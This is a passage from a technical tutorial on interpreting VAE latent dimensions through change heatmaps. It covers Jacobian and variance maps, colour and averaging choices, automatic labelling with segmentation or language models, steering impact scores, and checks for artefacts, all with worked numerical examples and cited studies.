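The matching is necessary because the numbering of latent dimensions is arbitrary, so dimension 1 in one run may do what dimension 3 does in another. Lang and colleagues split the dimensions of each run into an informative and an uninformative group by their KL, and take the run with the most informative dimensions as the reference. They then pair the informative dimensions of every other run with those of the reference, starting with the two maps that correlate most strongly. Once no remaining correlation exceeds a threshold, they match the remaining dimensions at random.

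This is the weakest part of the method, because two maps may correlate strongly even though their dimensions do different things. Horizontal and vertical movement, for example, can change almost the same pixels, as with the Gaussian blob. The threshold for the handwritten digits was only 0.3, and a leftover informative dimension can be paired with an unrelated one. An averaged map may therefore blend two effects. The paper's supplement includes maps from single runs, which are worth checking before trusting the average.

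### From variance to slope

The variance map is closely related to the Jacobian column. If dimension j moves by a small amount δ, the brightness of pixel p is approximately

gₚ(z + δeⱼ) ≈ gₚ(z) + δJₚⱼ.

Only δ differs from step to step. The constant gₚ(z) adds nothing to the variance, and the factor Jₚⱼ multiplies it by Jₚⱼ². Therefore

Vₚ ≈ Jₚⱼ² × Var(δ),

where Var(δ) is the variance of the grid, meaning the latent values at which the decoder runs. For L evenly spaced values from −a to a,

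Var(δ) = a²L(L + 1) / (3(L − 1)²).

For seven values of zⱼ from −3 to 3, the variance of zⱼ is 9 × 7 × 8 / (3 × 36), or 4.67. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the squares of −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 add up to 28, and 28/6 is 4.67. If a pixel's brightness is 0.5 + 0.1zⱼ, it rises from 0.2 to 0.8 over the traversal, and its variance is 0.1² × 4.67, or 0.047. The relation between the two variances is exact here because the brightness changes linearly with zⱼ.

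The grid variance matters when comparing maps. With 41 steps over the same range, it is 3.23 instead of 4.67, so the map is about 30% darker although the model hasn't changed. Changing the range has a larger effect. Lang and colleagues used −2 to 2 for digits and one unit on either side of the posterior mean for faces, with 1,000 steps in both cases, so the grid variances are 1.34 and 0.33, a fourfold difference. Dividing each map by its grid variance removes the effect of the grid and gives a squared slope per unit of the latent variable.

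However, "small" here means a small distance from the starting code. Adding more steps over the same range does not improve the approximation. Two pixels show how badly it can fail over the usual range of −3 to 3, with seven steps:

- A pixel with brightness 0.5 + 0.05zⱼ² has a slope of zero at zⱼ = 0, so the Jacobian predicts no variance. The actual variance is 0.035, not far below that of the straight-line pixel. The end-to-end difference is also zero, because the pixel is equally bright at both ends.
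- A pixel that switches from black to white along a steep S-curve, 1/(1 + e^(−10zⱼ)), has a slope of 2.5 at zero. The predicted variance is 29, but the actual variance is 0.25.

The variance map measures how much each pixel changes over a wide range of the latent variable, while the Jacobian column measures how sensitive the pixel is at one point, so it is worth computing both. If they look alike, the decoder is roughly linear over that range.

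### Reading a Jacobian column as a picture

Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*, used Jacobian columns as their main visual evidence. They compared two models with ten latent dimensions each, a β-VAE and a variant whose training loss also penalises the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, which pushes each dimension to affect few pixels.

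One dataset contained images of three identical black dots on a white background. For an arbitrary image, the six columns with the largest total effect showed individual dots moving separately in the variant but not in the β-VAE. The theory predicts this failure of the β-VAE for factors of equal strength, such as identical dots. On small patches of natural photographs, the β-VAE's columns covered the whole patch, while the variant's were concentrated in small regions.

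These heatmaps apply only near the code used to compute them. A dimension might move one dot in one part of the latent space and a different dot elsewhere. Rhodes and Lee tested for this with ten models of each kind. The variant did significantly better when they measured disentanglement among images whose factors differed from those of a central image by at most 1% of each factor's range. They found no significant difference over the full range. One neat column is therefore weak evidence about the dimension as a whole, and columns from several images are much more informative.

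(Their printed formula for estimating a column subtracts the changed picture from the original, which reverses the sign. This has no effect on a penalty that uses absolute values, but in a signed map it would swap brightening and darkening.)

The total brightness of a squared Jacobian map is also predictable from the encoder. Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, had already derived the relation between the Jacobian and the posterior covariance that Allen uses. For one dimension, with Gaussian pixel noise of variance 1, it reduces to

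Σₚ Jₚⱼ² = β(1/σⱼ² − 1).

An inactive dimension with σⱼ = 1 should have a completely black map. In the earlier example, the bracket is 4,999 for the position dimension (σⱼ² = 0.0002) and 0.108 for the inactive one (σⱼ = 0.95), so the squared entries of the position map should add up to about 46,000 times as much as those of the inactive dimension's map. This ratio is easy to check because it doesn't depend on β or the amount of pixel noise.

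The derivation assumes that the posterior is narrow enough for a second-order approximation of the decoder's log probability. Kumar and Poole compared the two sides on handwritten digits and found them close in many cases but not all. *Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) proved a matching result in the limit of vanishing pixel noise, but the proof assumes as many latent dimensions as pixels, which VAEs in practice don't have. A factor of two between the two sides therefore need not mean there is an error. But if a dimension has σⱼ near 1 and a bright map, the calculation or the scaling is probably wrong.

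### Heatmaps of faces and digits

Lang and colleagues applied FVH-LT to two image datasets.

| | CelebA (celebrity faces) | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 64 × 64, colour | 28 × 28, greyscale |
| Images averaged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training runs | 5 | 10 |
| Steps per traversal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Range | posterior mean ± 1 | −2 to 2 |
| Training time per run | about 4 minutes | about 2 minutes |
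| FVH-LT time per run | about 60 minutes | about 14 minutes |

In the face model, five dimensions appeared to control sex, hair style and colour, skin tone and lighting, the horizontal direction of the head, and the background. Dimension 4 was inactive. Traversing it produced no visible change, and its heatmap was completely dark.

The digit maps are harder to interpret. Four dimensions each appeared to switch between two digits: 3 and 2, 1 and 3, 7 and 3, and 0 and 1. The map for 0 and 1 shows a loop with a vertical line down the middle, like the two digits laid on top of each other. Another dimension turned a slanted 1 into a 3 and then kept changing the 3's slant and curvature, so it mixed the digit's identity with the style of writing. One traversal passed through 2, 3 and 8, and its map was a blend of all three. Without the row of pictures, such a blend would be difficult to tell from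 a change in stroke thickness.

The averaged maps are good evidence about where the pictures change, because they cover 1,000 images and several runs. The names are less certain. They come from the researchers' own inspection of the maps and of example traversals from a single run. Neither dataset has a list of true factors to compare them with, and the paper reports no test in which other people named the dimensions. (It does condense the maps into a single separation score.)

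For the faces, computing the heatmaps took about 15 times as long as training. Using 41 steps instead of 1,000 would cut the time from an hour to about two and a half minutes. For a smooth decoder, the heatmaps would look much the same once divided by the grid variance.

### Signed and absolute change

A variance map shows that a pixel changed but not whether it got brighter or darker. A signed map also shows the direction, usually on a two-colour scale, such as blue for darker and red for brighter, with a neutral colour at zero.

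Melinc and Zaplotnik (2023), in *3D-Var Data Assimilation Using a Variational Autoencoder*, made signed difference maps for a VAE with 100 latent dimensions, trained on global temperature maps. They encoded one day's weather, raised a single dimension by 1 and subtracted the original map from the result. Then they repeated this with the dimension lowered by 1. The two difference maps were not exact opposites, because the decoder is nonlinear. The patterns also varied from day to day, partly because of this nonlinearity and partly because the conversion back to degrees depends on the season.

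The five-pixel example behaves the same way. From the middle picture, a step to the right changes the pixels by (0, 0, −1, 1, 0), and a step to the left changes them by (0, 1, −1, 0, 0). Both steps darken pixel 3. The two maps add up to (0, 1, −2, 1, 0), whereas with a linear decoder they would add up to zero at every pixel. A single slope would be misleading at the pixels where the sum has large entries.

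Reporting only one direction of change is risky. *ExploreNet* (2026), which examines the latent channels of a diffusion image generator, changes each channel in both directions. It averages the mean absolute colour difference from a reference picture over the two directions, giving one number per channel for each text prompt. This number is useful for ranking channels but doesn't show where in the picture the change occurs. In a separate test, each of 576 altered pictures received a rating from 0 (no obvious difference) to 4 (a very large difference). Such ratings are a useful supplement to any pixel measure, because a slight shift of a fine texture can change many pixels without being noticeable.

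Signed maps are best for a single image. Absolute or squared maps are safer for averages, because positive and negative changes can cancel.

### Colour channels

A colour picture has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so each formula gives three maps. Converting the pictures to greyscale first can hide a change in colour. Suppose a pixel changes from reddish (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) to bluish (0.3, 0.3, 0.9). The average of the three channels is 0.5 both times, so a map based on it shows no change. The channels themselves change by 0.6, 0 and 0.6. The mean of these changes is 0.4, and their root mean square (the square root of the average squared change) is 0.49.

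It is therefore better to compute the change in each channel and then combine the results. The root mean square is a way to combine them into a single brightness value that suits a heatmap based on variance, since it averages the three squared changes and takes the root.

Lang and colleagues instead kept the colour channels distinct. They computed a variance map for each channel, normalised the maps together and merged them into one colour picture. The red channel varied most in reddish regions, and all three channels varied about equally in grey or white ones. This is informative for dimensions that affect lighting or skin tone, but a reader can easily mistake the colours in the map for colours in the face, so the caption has to explain them.

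### Averaging over images

FVH-LT makes a map for each image and then averages the maps. The order matters here too, because averaging the pictures first can hide changes. Suppose a dimension raises a pixel from 0.2 to 0.8 in one image and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 in another. The averaged pictures have a value of 0.5 at both ends of the traversal, so no change appears. Averaging the maps instead gives an end-to-end difference of 0.6.

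DRVI, a software package for gene-expression data, handles variation between starting codes in a similar way. Its traversal function draws 100 noisy starting codes and by default takes 20 steps along each dimension. At each step it subtracts the output for the unaltered code from the output for the altered code, using the same noise in both so that it cancels as far as possible. The function stores the signed difference for every step and starting code, so the user can decide later how to average them.

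The individual maps are worth keeping because an average can hide a rare effect. If a dimension changes a pixel by 0.8 in one image out of ten and not at all in the others, the mean absolute change is 0.08, the same as for a dimension that changes the pixel by 0.08 in every image. The root mean square change distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0.25 for the rare effect and 0.08 for the uniform one. A second map of the spread across images shows the difference directly.

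Averaging also assumes that the same pixel shows roughly the same thing in each image, which is reasonable for centred faces. If a shape can appear anywhere in the picture, a dimension that changes only its size affects different pixels in every image. The average map is then a blur, and a few individual maps are more informative than the average of a thousand.

### One brightness scale for all the maps

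Plotting software often rescales each image so that its largest value appears white. This is a serious mistake for change heatmaps because it makes every dimension look equally active. In the example below, an active dimension changes five pixels by up to 0.45, and an inactive one changes them by at most 0.001.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active: actual change | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
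| Active: own maximum | 0.04 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Inactive: actual change | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| Inactive: own maximum | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Inactive: common scale | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The inactive dimension looks busier than the active one when each map is scaled to its own maximum. But a change of 0.001 is invisible in the traversal, because it is only about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image. The inactive map is black on the common scale, where 1 stands for a change of 0.45.

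In real models, some dimensions change the image much more than others. Kato and colleagues ranked the dimensions of their face model by variance and displayed traversals of nine. The top three changed the face clearly, three just after the 20th changed it less, and three just after the 200th changed almost nothing. Scaling each heatmap to its own maximum would give all nine a white peak. In Nakagawa and colleagues' face model, the changes shrink gradually after the first ten dimensions, and the heatmaps show this ranking only if they share a common scale.

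A shared colour scale shows differences in strength between heatmaps only if each map has not already been normalised separately. *Preserve to Compress* (2026), a paper on image compression, divides each model's latent code by its own overall root mean square, then draws the heatmaps on one colour scale. This suits its purpose, which is to compare spatial patterns between models whose codes have different units. In a set of change heatmaps from one model, the same division would remove the differences in strength, so readers could no longer use the shared colour scale to compare how strong the changes are.

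On a common scale, one strong dimension, such as background brightness, can make the rest look black. Plotting the variance makes this worse because it squares the changes. If a dimension's changes are a sixteenth as large as the strongest, its variance is only 1/256 of the maximum and practically invisible. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is a sixteenth of the maximum and still shows as dark grey. The standard deviation is therefore better for display, and it is also in units of brightness.

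If some maps are still too dark, a logarithmic scale can help, as long as every map uses the same lower limit and that limit is above the numerical noise. Another option is to print each map twice, once on the common scale and once on its own scale, and to label it with its maximum change (such as "maximum 0.001"), which prevents most misreadings.

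## From changed pixels to a named feature

A change heatmap shows where a picture changes. To call a dimension "position of the road edge", an investigator also needs to know which object occupies those pixels and how it changes. The heatmap alone cannot show this, because different changes to an object can alter the same pixels by the same amount.

### One heatmap, three possible causes

The table below has the first and last pictures of three traversals, each picture being a row of five pixels.

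| What happens | First picture | Last picture | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object moves one pixel to the right | 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| An object gets brighter | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| An object gets longer | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0 |

A signed map would show the movement, since one pixel darkens while its neighbour brightens, but it would still be identical for the brighter object and the longer one. A viewer can easily tell all three changes apart by looking at the pictures.

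A strip of pictures has the opposite weakness, because viewers tend to watch the most prominent object and miss a faint change elsewhere. If a car seems to get closer across the strip but the heatmap is also bright along the kerb, "distance to the car" is an incomplete name for the latent variable.

A sensible way to name a feature is to list the regions that change in the heatmap, find each one in the strip, and write down the object and the property that changes. Repeating this from other starting images rules out names that fit only one picture. A specific name, such as "raising this dimension moves the right-hand road edge inwards", is also easier to refute on the next image than "road edge".

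Batra and Sukhatme (2025), in *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, named dimensions by eye from strips alone. Their model had learned from camera images of a robot arm picking up a red cube, and they varied single dimensions from −1 to 1. One dimension moved the cube sideways. Another showed the cube either on the table or in the gripper, with nothing in between, so "cube lifted or not" would be a better name for it than "height of the cube". A heatmap for that dimension would show two bright patches, as if there were two cubes. Batra and Sukhatme suspect that the jump occurs partly because their latent values are discrete, and partly because the states before and after the lift matter most for the task.

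The training data also limit how far anyone can trust a name. When Batra and Sukhatme changed the table's colour in simulation, the robot's performance collapsed. They suspect that the model had not separated the table's colour from the object's, because the two had not varied independently in the training data. A dimension that looks like "cube colour" may therefore also respond to the table's colour.

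### The automatic latent perturbation tool

Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, automated part of this work for a driving model. Its VAE compresses each camera image, 78 pixels high and 200 wide, into 32 latent dimensions. A small recurrent network with 19 units then turns the code into a steering command. Inspecting 32 strips by hand for every image is slow, and the researchers also wanted an easy way to spot uninformative dimensions. For one image and one dimension, their automatic latent perturbation tool works as follows:

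1. Encode the image to get its latent code and posterior standard deviations.
2. Raise the dimension by two posterior standard deviations and decode. Then lower it by two from its original value and decode again.
3. Subtract the second picture from the first.
4. Divide the difference by its largest value.
5. Keep the pixels whose value exceeds the 90th percentile.
6. Group the kept pixels into connected regions.
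7. Find the most common class in each region, using DeepLabV3+, a segmentation model that assigns every pixel of a photograph to a class such as road or car.
8. Add one to that class's count for each region, and return the counts with the difference image.

The paper's prose instead describes choosing the classes with the most selected pixels. The two rules can give different results. Suppose the selection contains one car-shaped region of 900 pixels and twelve five-pixel specks of vegetation. Counting pixels gives "car", by 900 to 60, but counting regions gives "vegetation", by 12 to 1.

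Bairouk and colleagues found that different dimensions affected features such as road edges and vehicle silhouettes. They support these names with a handful of example images overlaid with heatmaps, and they don't measure how often the automatic labels are right. A segmentation model normally labels areas rather than the boundaries between them, so the name "road edge" goes beyond what it provides. A bright edge in the heatmap also doesn't show whether the road bends, widens or just contrasts more with the verge.

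### What the percentile cutoff selects

In an image of 78 by 200 pixels, about 1,560 of the 15,600 pixels exceed the 90th percentile for any dimension, even an inactive one, unless many values are tied. For an inactive dimension, step 4 scales the map to its own maximum, and step 5 then keeps the top tenth of what is practically noise. The segmentation model labels whatever lies there, so an inactive dimension gets a label just as an active one does, which defeats one of the tool's purposes.

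Selecting a fixed share of pixels is also a problem for active dimensions. If the only real change is in a distant car of 150 pixels, the other 1,410 selected pixels come from elsewhere in the picture. If a dimension brightens the whole scene, the tool selects only a tenth of the changed pixels.

Another flaw is that the cutoff keeps only the highest values of a signed difference, so it normally drops pixels that darken when the dimension increases. When a pale lane marking moves to the right, the tool keeps its new position but drops its old one. When a dark car grows against a pale road, the pixels it newly covers all darken, so the tool labels something other than the car.

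The direction of a latent dimension is arbitrary, which makes this worse. Reversing the sign of every code along one dimension, and adjusting the encoder and decoder to match, gives a model that produces exactly the same pictures. But in the reversed model the growing car's pixels would have positive values, and the tool would report "car". (If every pixel darkens, the largest value is negative, and dividing by it reverses all the signs. The tool then selects the pixels that darken most.)

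These problems follow from the algorithm as printed, and the researchers' actual code may differ.

### A fixed threshold on absolute change

The simplest repair is to replace steps 4 and 5 with a fixed threshold t and keep pixel p only if

|xₚ⁺ − xₚ⁻| > t,

where xₚ⁺ and xₚ⁻ are its brightness in the two decoded pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, t = 0.05 is a reasonable start, equal to about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image. For colour pictures, the root mean square over the three channels can take the place of the absolute difference. If no pixel passes, the tool should return "no visible effect" instead of a class.

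The traversal range also needs to change, because posterior-sized steps make strong and weak dimensions look alike. The range of the dataset's posterior means is again the better choice, because an inactive dimension barely moves over it and the threshold can then separate inactive dimensions from active ones.

The labelling step benefits from two further changes:

- Segmenting both decoded pictures as well as the input. If a car appears where there was empty road, the input image contains only "road" at that place. Decoded pictures are often blurry, though, so their labels need a check by eye.
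- Comparing each class's share of the changed pixels with its share of the picture. If road covers 50% of the picture and 55% of the changed pixels, its ratio is 1.1. If cars cover 4% of the picture and 20% of the changed pixels, theirs is 5, and cars are the better candidate even though more road pixels changed.

### Names written by a model

Segmentation can identify the object that changes, such as a car, but not describe the change, such as the car getting closer. To get that description, some researchers give the strip of pictures to a multimodal language model, as *Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models* (2024) proposed. Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *LatentExplainer*. They decode five pictures per row, moving one VAE dimension from −3 to 3 in steps of 1.5. For models designed for disentanglement, they show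 two rows with different settings of the other dimensions and tell the language model that both rows show the same pattern of change. The language model then has to describe the pattern in one sentence.

The method repeats the question several times and converts each answer into a vector whose direction reflects its meaning. If the average similarity between answers falls below 0.26, the output is "No clear explanation". Otherwise, the output is the answer most similar to the rest. Unlike the percentile cutoff, this similarity threshold can leave an inactive dimension unnamed.

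On 3DShapes (also called Shapes3D), GPT-4o alone scored 5.5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. The full method scored 25.4. Removing the instruction about the two rows lowered the score to 5.4, while removing the similarity check lowered it to 17.0, so the instruction accounts for most of the gain. Current language models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these figures are a poor guide to what the approach can do today.

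The scores measure agreement with three annotators who looked at the same pictures, even though 3DShapes has known factors to compare with. A language model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and the similarity check would pass that answer.

Heatmaps can mislead a language model that names features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) studied features inside image encoders. One of its naming methods showed a language model the five images that activated a feature most, each overlaid with a heatmap. The paper then examined 300 features for which this method worked much worse than an alternative and the alternative usually pointed to the background. The heatmap-based names described an animal in over 40% of these cases. For example, a feature for branches was named as a bird on a branch. Hiding the inactive parts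 of the images instead of adding a heatmap reduced the share to between 6% and 8%.

The 300 features were extreme cases, so 40% is not a general error rate. Hiding the surroundings also has a drawback. The heatmap versions did better, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly, on a test that generated new images from each name and checked whether the feature responded. For a latent traversal, it seems best to provide two strips, one complete and one with the unchanged pixels hidden.

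Ferrando and colleagues also used segmentation to test existing names, which is a better use for it than producing them. A segmentation model marks the pixels that fit the name, and the score is the overlap between those pixels and the feature's active region, divided by their combined area. The same score works for a thresholded change heatmap. If 400 pixels change, the model marks 500, and 300 belong to both, the score is 300/600, or 0.5. The score tests only the object in the name, so "the car gets closer" and "the car turns red" would score the same.

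### Lighting, viewpoint and other factors without a region

Some factors change the whole picture. Suppose a lighting dimension multiplies every pixel by 1.5, so that values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Each pixel changes by half its original value (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), so the heatmap looks like a dim copy of the picture. Using a segmentation to label this dimension would therefore only give the name of the brightest object.

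If a dimension multiplies every pixel's brightness by 1.5, a scatter plot of final against initial brightness shows a straight line through zero with a slope of 1.5. If it adds the same amount to every pixel, the slope is 1 and the line crosses the vertical axis at that amount. Pixels far from the line suggest another change, such as a moving shadow.

A change of viewpoint produces a heatmap that resembles a line drawing, because edges move while the insides of plain surfaces stay much the same. The direction of movement helps identify the change, and it can be measured with optical flow, which estimates how each part of a picture moves between two frames. If everything shifts sideways by a similar amount, the camera has probably turned. If nearby objects shift more than distant ones, the camera has moved sideways, and if everything spreads outwards from one point, it has moved forwards.

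*Unsupervised Representation Learning from Sparse Transformation Analysis* (2024) trains a model on segmentation maps of street videos and uses such maps to name the changes. In one traversal the pavement on the right shrinks, and the suggested name is "turning left". In another the area of the car in front expands, which suggests getting closer to it. The paper presents these as reasonable interpretations, since the videos have no list of true factors. However, the pavement could instead be narrower, and the car could be larger. A real turn would also shift the buildings, so checking the rest of the picture helps to choose between interpretations.

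Latent dimensions can be named more reliably when the images come with measurements. The simulated galaxy images in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* have recorded values for the galaxy's radius, two directions of stretching, total brightness and blur. Brightness, blur and radius all affect the same patch of sky, so location alone can't distinguish them. The paper's model ties chosen dimensions to recorded factors during training, and scatter plots then show whether each dimension follows its factor. When the model was given the radius and the two stretching factors, each matched its own dimension. Brightness was spread over the remaining dimensions, so none of them can be named "brightness".

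A measurement can be easy to recover from the whole code even when it is spread across several dimensions. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests this on a VAE that generates driving manoeuvres. A linear formula applied to the whole code accounts for at least 94% of the variance in quantities such as starting and final speed. Some of the quantities recovered this way are concentrated in one dimension, but other dimensions also contribute.

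### From pixels to decisions

In the driving model of Bairouk and colleagues, the decoder and the steering network each apply their own function to the latent code, so the steering network never receives the decoded picture. A dimension could change the colour of a whole hedge without affecting the steering, while one that bends the road slightly near the horizon could alter few pixels but change the steering command a lot. The training loss also includes the steering error, so a dimension might carry information for steering that the decoder barely uses, and its heatmap would be black.

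The researchers therefore measured the effect on steering separately. Let y⁰ be the steering prediction for the original code, and y⁺ and y⁻ the predictions after raising and lowering dimension j by two posterior standard deviations. The impact score is

Iⱼ = (|y⁺ − y⁰| + |y⁻ − y⁰| + |y⁺ − y⁻|) / 3.

If the predictions are 1.0 for the original code, 1.6 after raising the dimension and 0.7 after lowering it, the score is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3, or 0.6. The three distances between three numbers add up to twice the gap between the largest and the smallest, so the score is two thirds of that gap. The score measures how far the steering moves but not whether it moves left or right.

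For the 10% of predictions with the largest steering errors, the scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, with an especially wide spread for dimension 2. For the 10% with the smallest errors, they ranged from 0 to 0.5. Bairouk and colleagues suggest that the high-scoring dimensions may reflect unexpected conditions or moving obstacles. Sharp bends could also explain the pattern if both the errors and the response to a change in the code are larger on such bends. Comparing images with similar steering commands would help separate the two explanations.

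Steering was less accurate with the VAE. The average test error was 4.67, compared with 3.22 reported in an earlier paper for the same type of steering network with an ordinary convolutional feature extractor. The errors varied greatly between the ten parts of the dataset, with standard deviations of 3.74 and 3.92.

Makiyeh, Bastourous and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Flow Matters*, trained both versions again on camera images alone and found errors of 5.68 for the VAE and 3.68 for the other version. The VAE did worse on all ten parts, which is good evidence that the difference is real. When they added optical flow to the input, the errors fell to 1.82 and 1.64, so most of the difference disappeared.

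They also calculated impact scores, this time with a fixed step of 0.3 in every dimension. The steering error of the model with optical flow varied less under these changes, which they interpret as robustness. Its impact scores on the worst predictions were higher, which they also see as a strength because it might help recognise unusual situations. But a higher score means that the same change moves the steering further, which would normally suggest less robustness. Their interpretation needs a direct test on unusual inputs.

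More recently, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*) extracted features from a driving planner with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. They then edited camera images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or pedestrian, and recorded which features responded. Separately, they amplified each of the most responsive features and measured the change in braking.

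A feature's response to a visible edit was a poor guide to its effect on braking. The directions of the two matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the other. Imperfect image edits may have weakened the relationship.

Part of the reason may be that the planner also receives the intended route and the car's recent motion. In a test on 9,000 images, these two inputs alone accounted for 67% of the variance in the features. To find out how a dimension affects a decision, an investigator has to change the dimension and measure the decision.

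## Checking that the result is not an artefact

The evidence for a name such as "position of the road edge" is a heatmap and a few rows of pictures, and both can look convincing even when the name is wrong. Six common problems can cause this. Most of the tests below take minutes on a small model, but two need extra training runs.

### Pixel change is not the same as visible change

Suppose one dimension makes a face smile and also shifts the boundary between a dark jacket and a white wall by one pixel. The boundary is 60 pixels long, and brightness jumps from 0 to 1 across it. The smile changes 100 pixels around the mouth by 0.2 each.

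| | Pixels changed | Change per pixel | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket edge moves | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | 60 |
| Face smiles | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |

The squared change is 15 times as large for the edge as for the smile, although most viewers would notice only the smile. In a heatmap, this problem appears as thin bright lines along outlines and very little elsewhere.

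A perceptual distance such as LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is a useful second measure. LPIPS passes both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. These activations respond to patterns over small areas, so a one-pixel shift affects them less. For example, an activation for "vertical edge in this block" might go from 0.90 to 0.88 when the jacket moves, while one for "upturned mouth" goes from 0.2 to 0.7. The squared differences are 0.0004 and 0.25, so the mouth now ranks above the jacket, reversing the pixel-based ranking.

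In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) applied LPIPS to generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. They calculated which directions in latent space change the LPIPS distance fastest and slowest at a given latent code. This is the Jacobian calculation with network activations in place of pixels.

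185 people then viewed the resulting changes. For the ten fastest directions, 93.5% reported seeing a change, compared with 48.5% for the ten slowest, even though the steps along the fastest directions were 5 to 10 times smaller. This is good evidence that LPIPS tracks visible change. The 48.5% is harder to interpret, because the larger steps may have produced faint real changes, or people may report a change whenever they are asked about one. A repeat of the study could include trials with identical pictures to measure how often people report a change when there is none.

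A large perceptual change isn't always easy to name. On a nine-point scale for difficulty, participants rated the fastest directions at 4.91 and random directions that excluded the 15 fastest at 4.82, which is no real difference.

For a traversal, ranking the dimensions by both pixel change and LPIPS is enough. If a dimension ranks high by pixel change and low by LPIPS, it probably shifts sharp edges or fine texture. LPIPS is less suitable for weather maps or medical scans because its network was trained on ordinary photographs. For those images, a measurement from the field itself, such as the area of a tumour, is a better second measure.

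### The effect depends on the starting code

Raising and lowering a dimension by the same amount need not have opposite effects, as in the weather maps of Melinc and Zaplotnik. If d⁺ and d⁻ are the two signed change maps, a simple measure of the asymmetry is

A = ‖d⁺ + d⁻‖ / (‖d⁺‖ + ‖d⁻‖),

where ‖d‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. A is 0 for exact opposites and 1 for identical maps. For the bright spot that moves along five pixels, whose two maps add up to (0, 1, −2, 1, 0), A is √6 / (2√2), or 0.87. That dimension does nothing but move the spot. A high value therefore means that a single slope misrepresents the dimension, while its name may still be correct.

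A more serious problem arises if a latent variable's effect differs between images, as it also did in the weather model. To check whether the season alone caused this, Melinc and Zaplotnik compared 15 April 2019 with 15 April 2020, and the maps still differed.

Across four dates in 2019, a dimension's large-scale pattern stayed much the same and varied mainly in strength, but features smaller than about 1,000 km changed visibly. A name for the broad pattern would therefore still fit on other days, but a name based on a small feature might not.

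They also tested whether the decoder's response differed between the two April dates by more than chance. They added random noise of the same size to both latent codes, decoded 150 noisy versions of each and calculated the standard deviation at every point on the map. They did this 100 times per date and averaged the results. The two dates' averages differed by at least one standard deviation of the repeats on 66% of the Earth's surface, and by at least three on 22%. With 100 repeats per average, a gap of one standard deviation is about seven times the standard error of the difference, which is too large to be due to chance.

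This test changed all 100 latent dimensions at once. For a single dimension and an ordinary decoder, repeats are unnecessary because the same code always gives the same picture. The spread over starting images needs reporting, since an average can hide an effect that appears in only a few images. With ten random images, an investigator can calculate the total change for each image and the correlation between heatmaps for each of the 45 pairs of images, then report the median and the lowest value.

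How much the starting code matters varies between models. Wang and Ponce took the directions found at one code and measured how fast each changed the picture at a second code. They then correlated the logarithms of these rates with those for the second code's own directions. The average correlation was 0.93 for BigGAN. For two versions of StyleGAN, it was 0.64 to 0.73 in the input latent space and 0.87 to 0.89 in an intermediate one. Because the rates span five to ten orders of magnitude, they can differ severalfold even when the correlation is high. The correlation also doesn't show whether a direction changes the same features of the picture at both codes.

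### The traversal leaves the data

Strange pictures suggest that a traversal has gone beyond the training codes, but normal-looking pictures are only weak evidence that it hasn't. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021), Leeb, Bauer and colleagues trained a VAE with two latent dimensions on handwritten digits. The codes of real images lay close to the prior, yet codes near the edge of a square running from −4 to 4 in each dimension still produced recognisable digits.

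Their method, called latent responses, detects this without relying on the look of the pictures:

1. Decode a latent code z into a picture.
2. Encode that picture and keep the posterior mean, h(z).
3. Compare h(z) with z.

The method works because the noise in VAE training makes the decoder less sensitive to small changes in the code. h(z) should therefore be close to z when z lies among the codes of real images. If z lies outside them, the decoder tends to produce something like a training image, which the encoder maps to a code nearer to those of real images.

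Suppose the codes for a shape's horizontal position run from −2 to 2. Setting the dimension to 1, 2, 3 and 4 and re-encoding the resulting pictures might give values of 1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1. The pictures at 3 and 4 look fine but only repeat the shape at its last position. Plotting the re-encoded values against the chosen ones shows where the useful range ends.

#### The latent response matrix

Leeb and colleagues summarise these responses in a matrix with one row and one column per latent dimension:

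Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(z′) − hₖ(z))²].

Here z is a random draw from the prior, and z′ is the same code with dimension j replaced by a new draw. E is the average over many such pairs, and hₖ is the re-encoded value of dimension k. The entry Mⱼₖ measures how much hₖ changes when dimension j is replaced.

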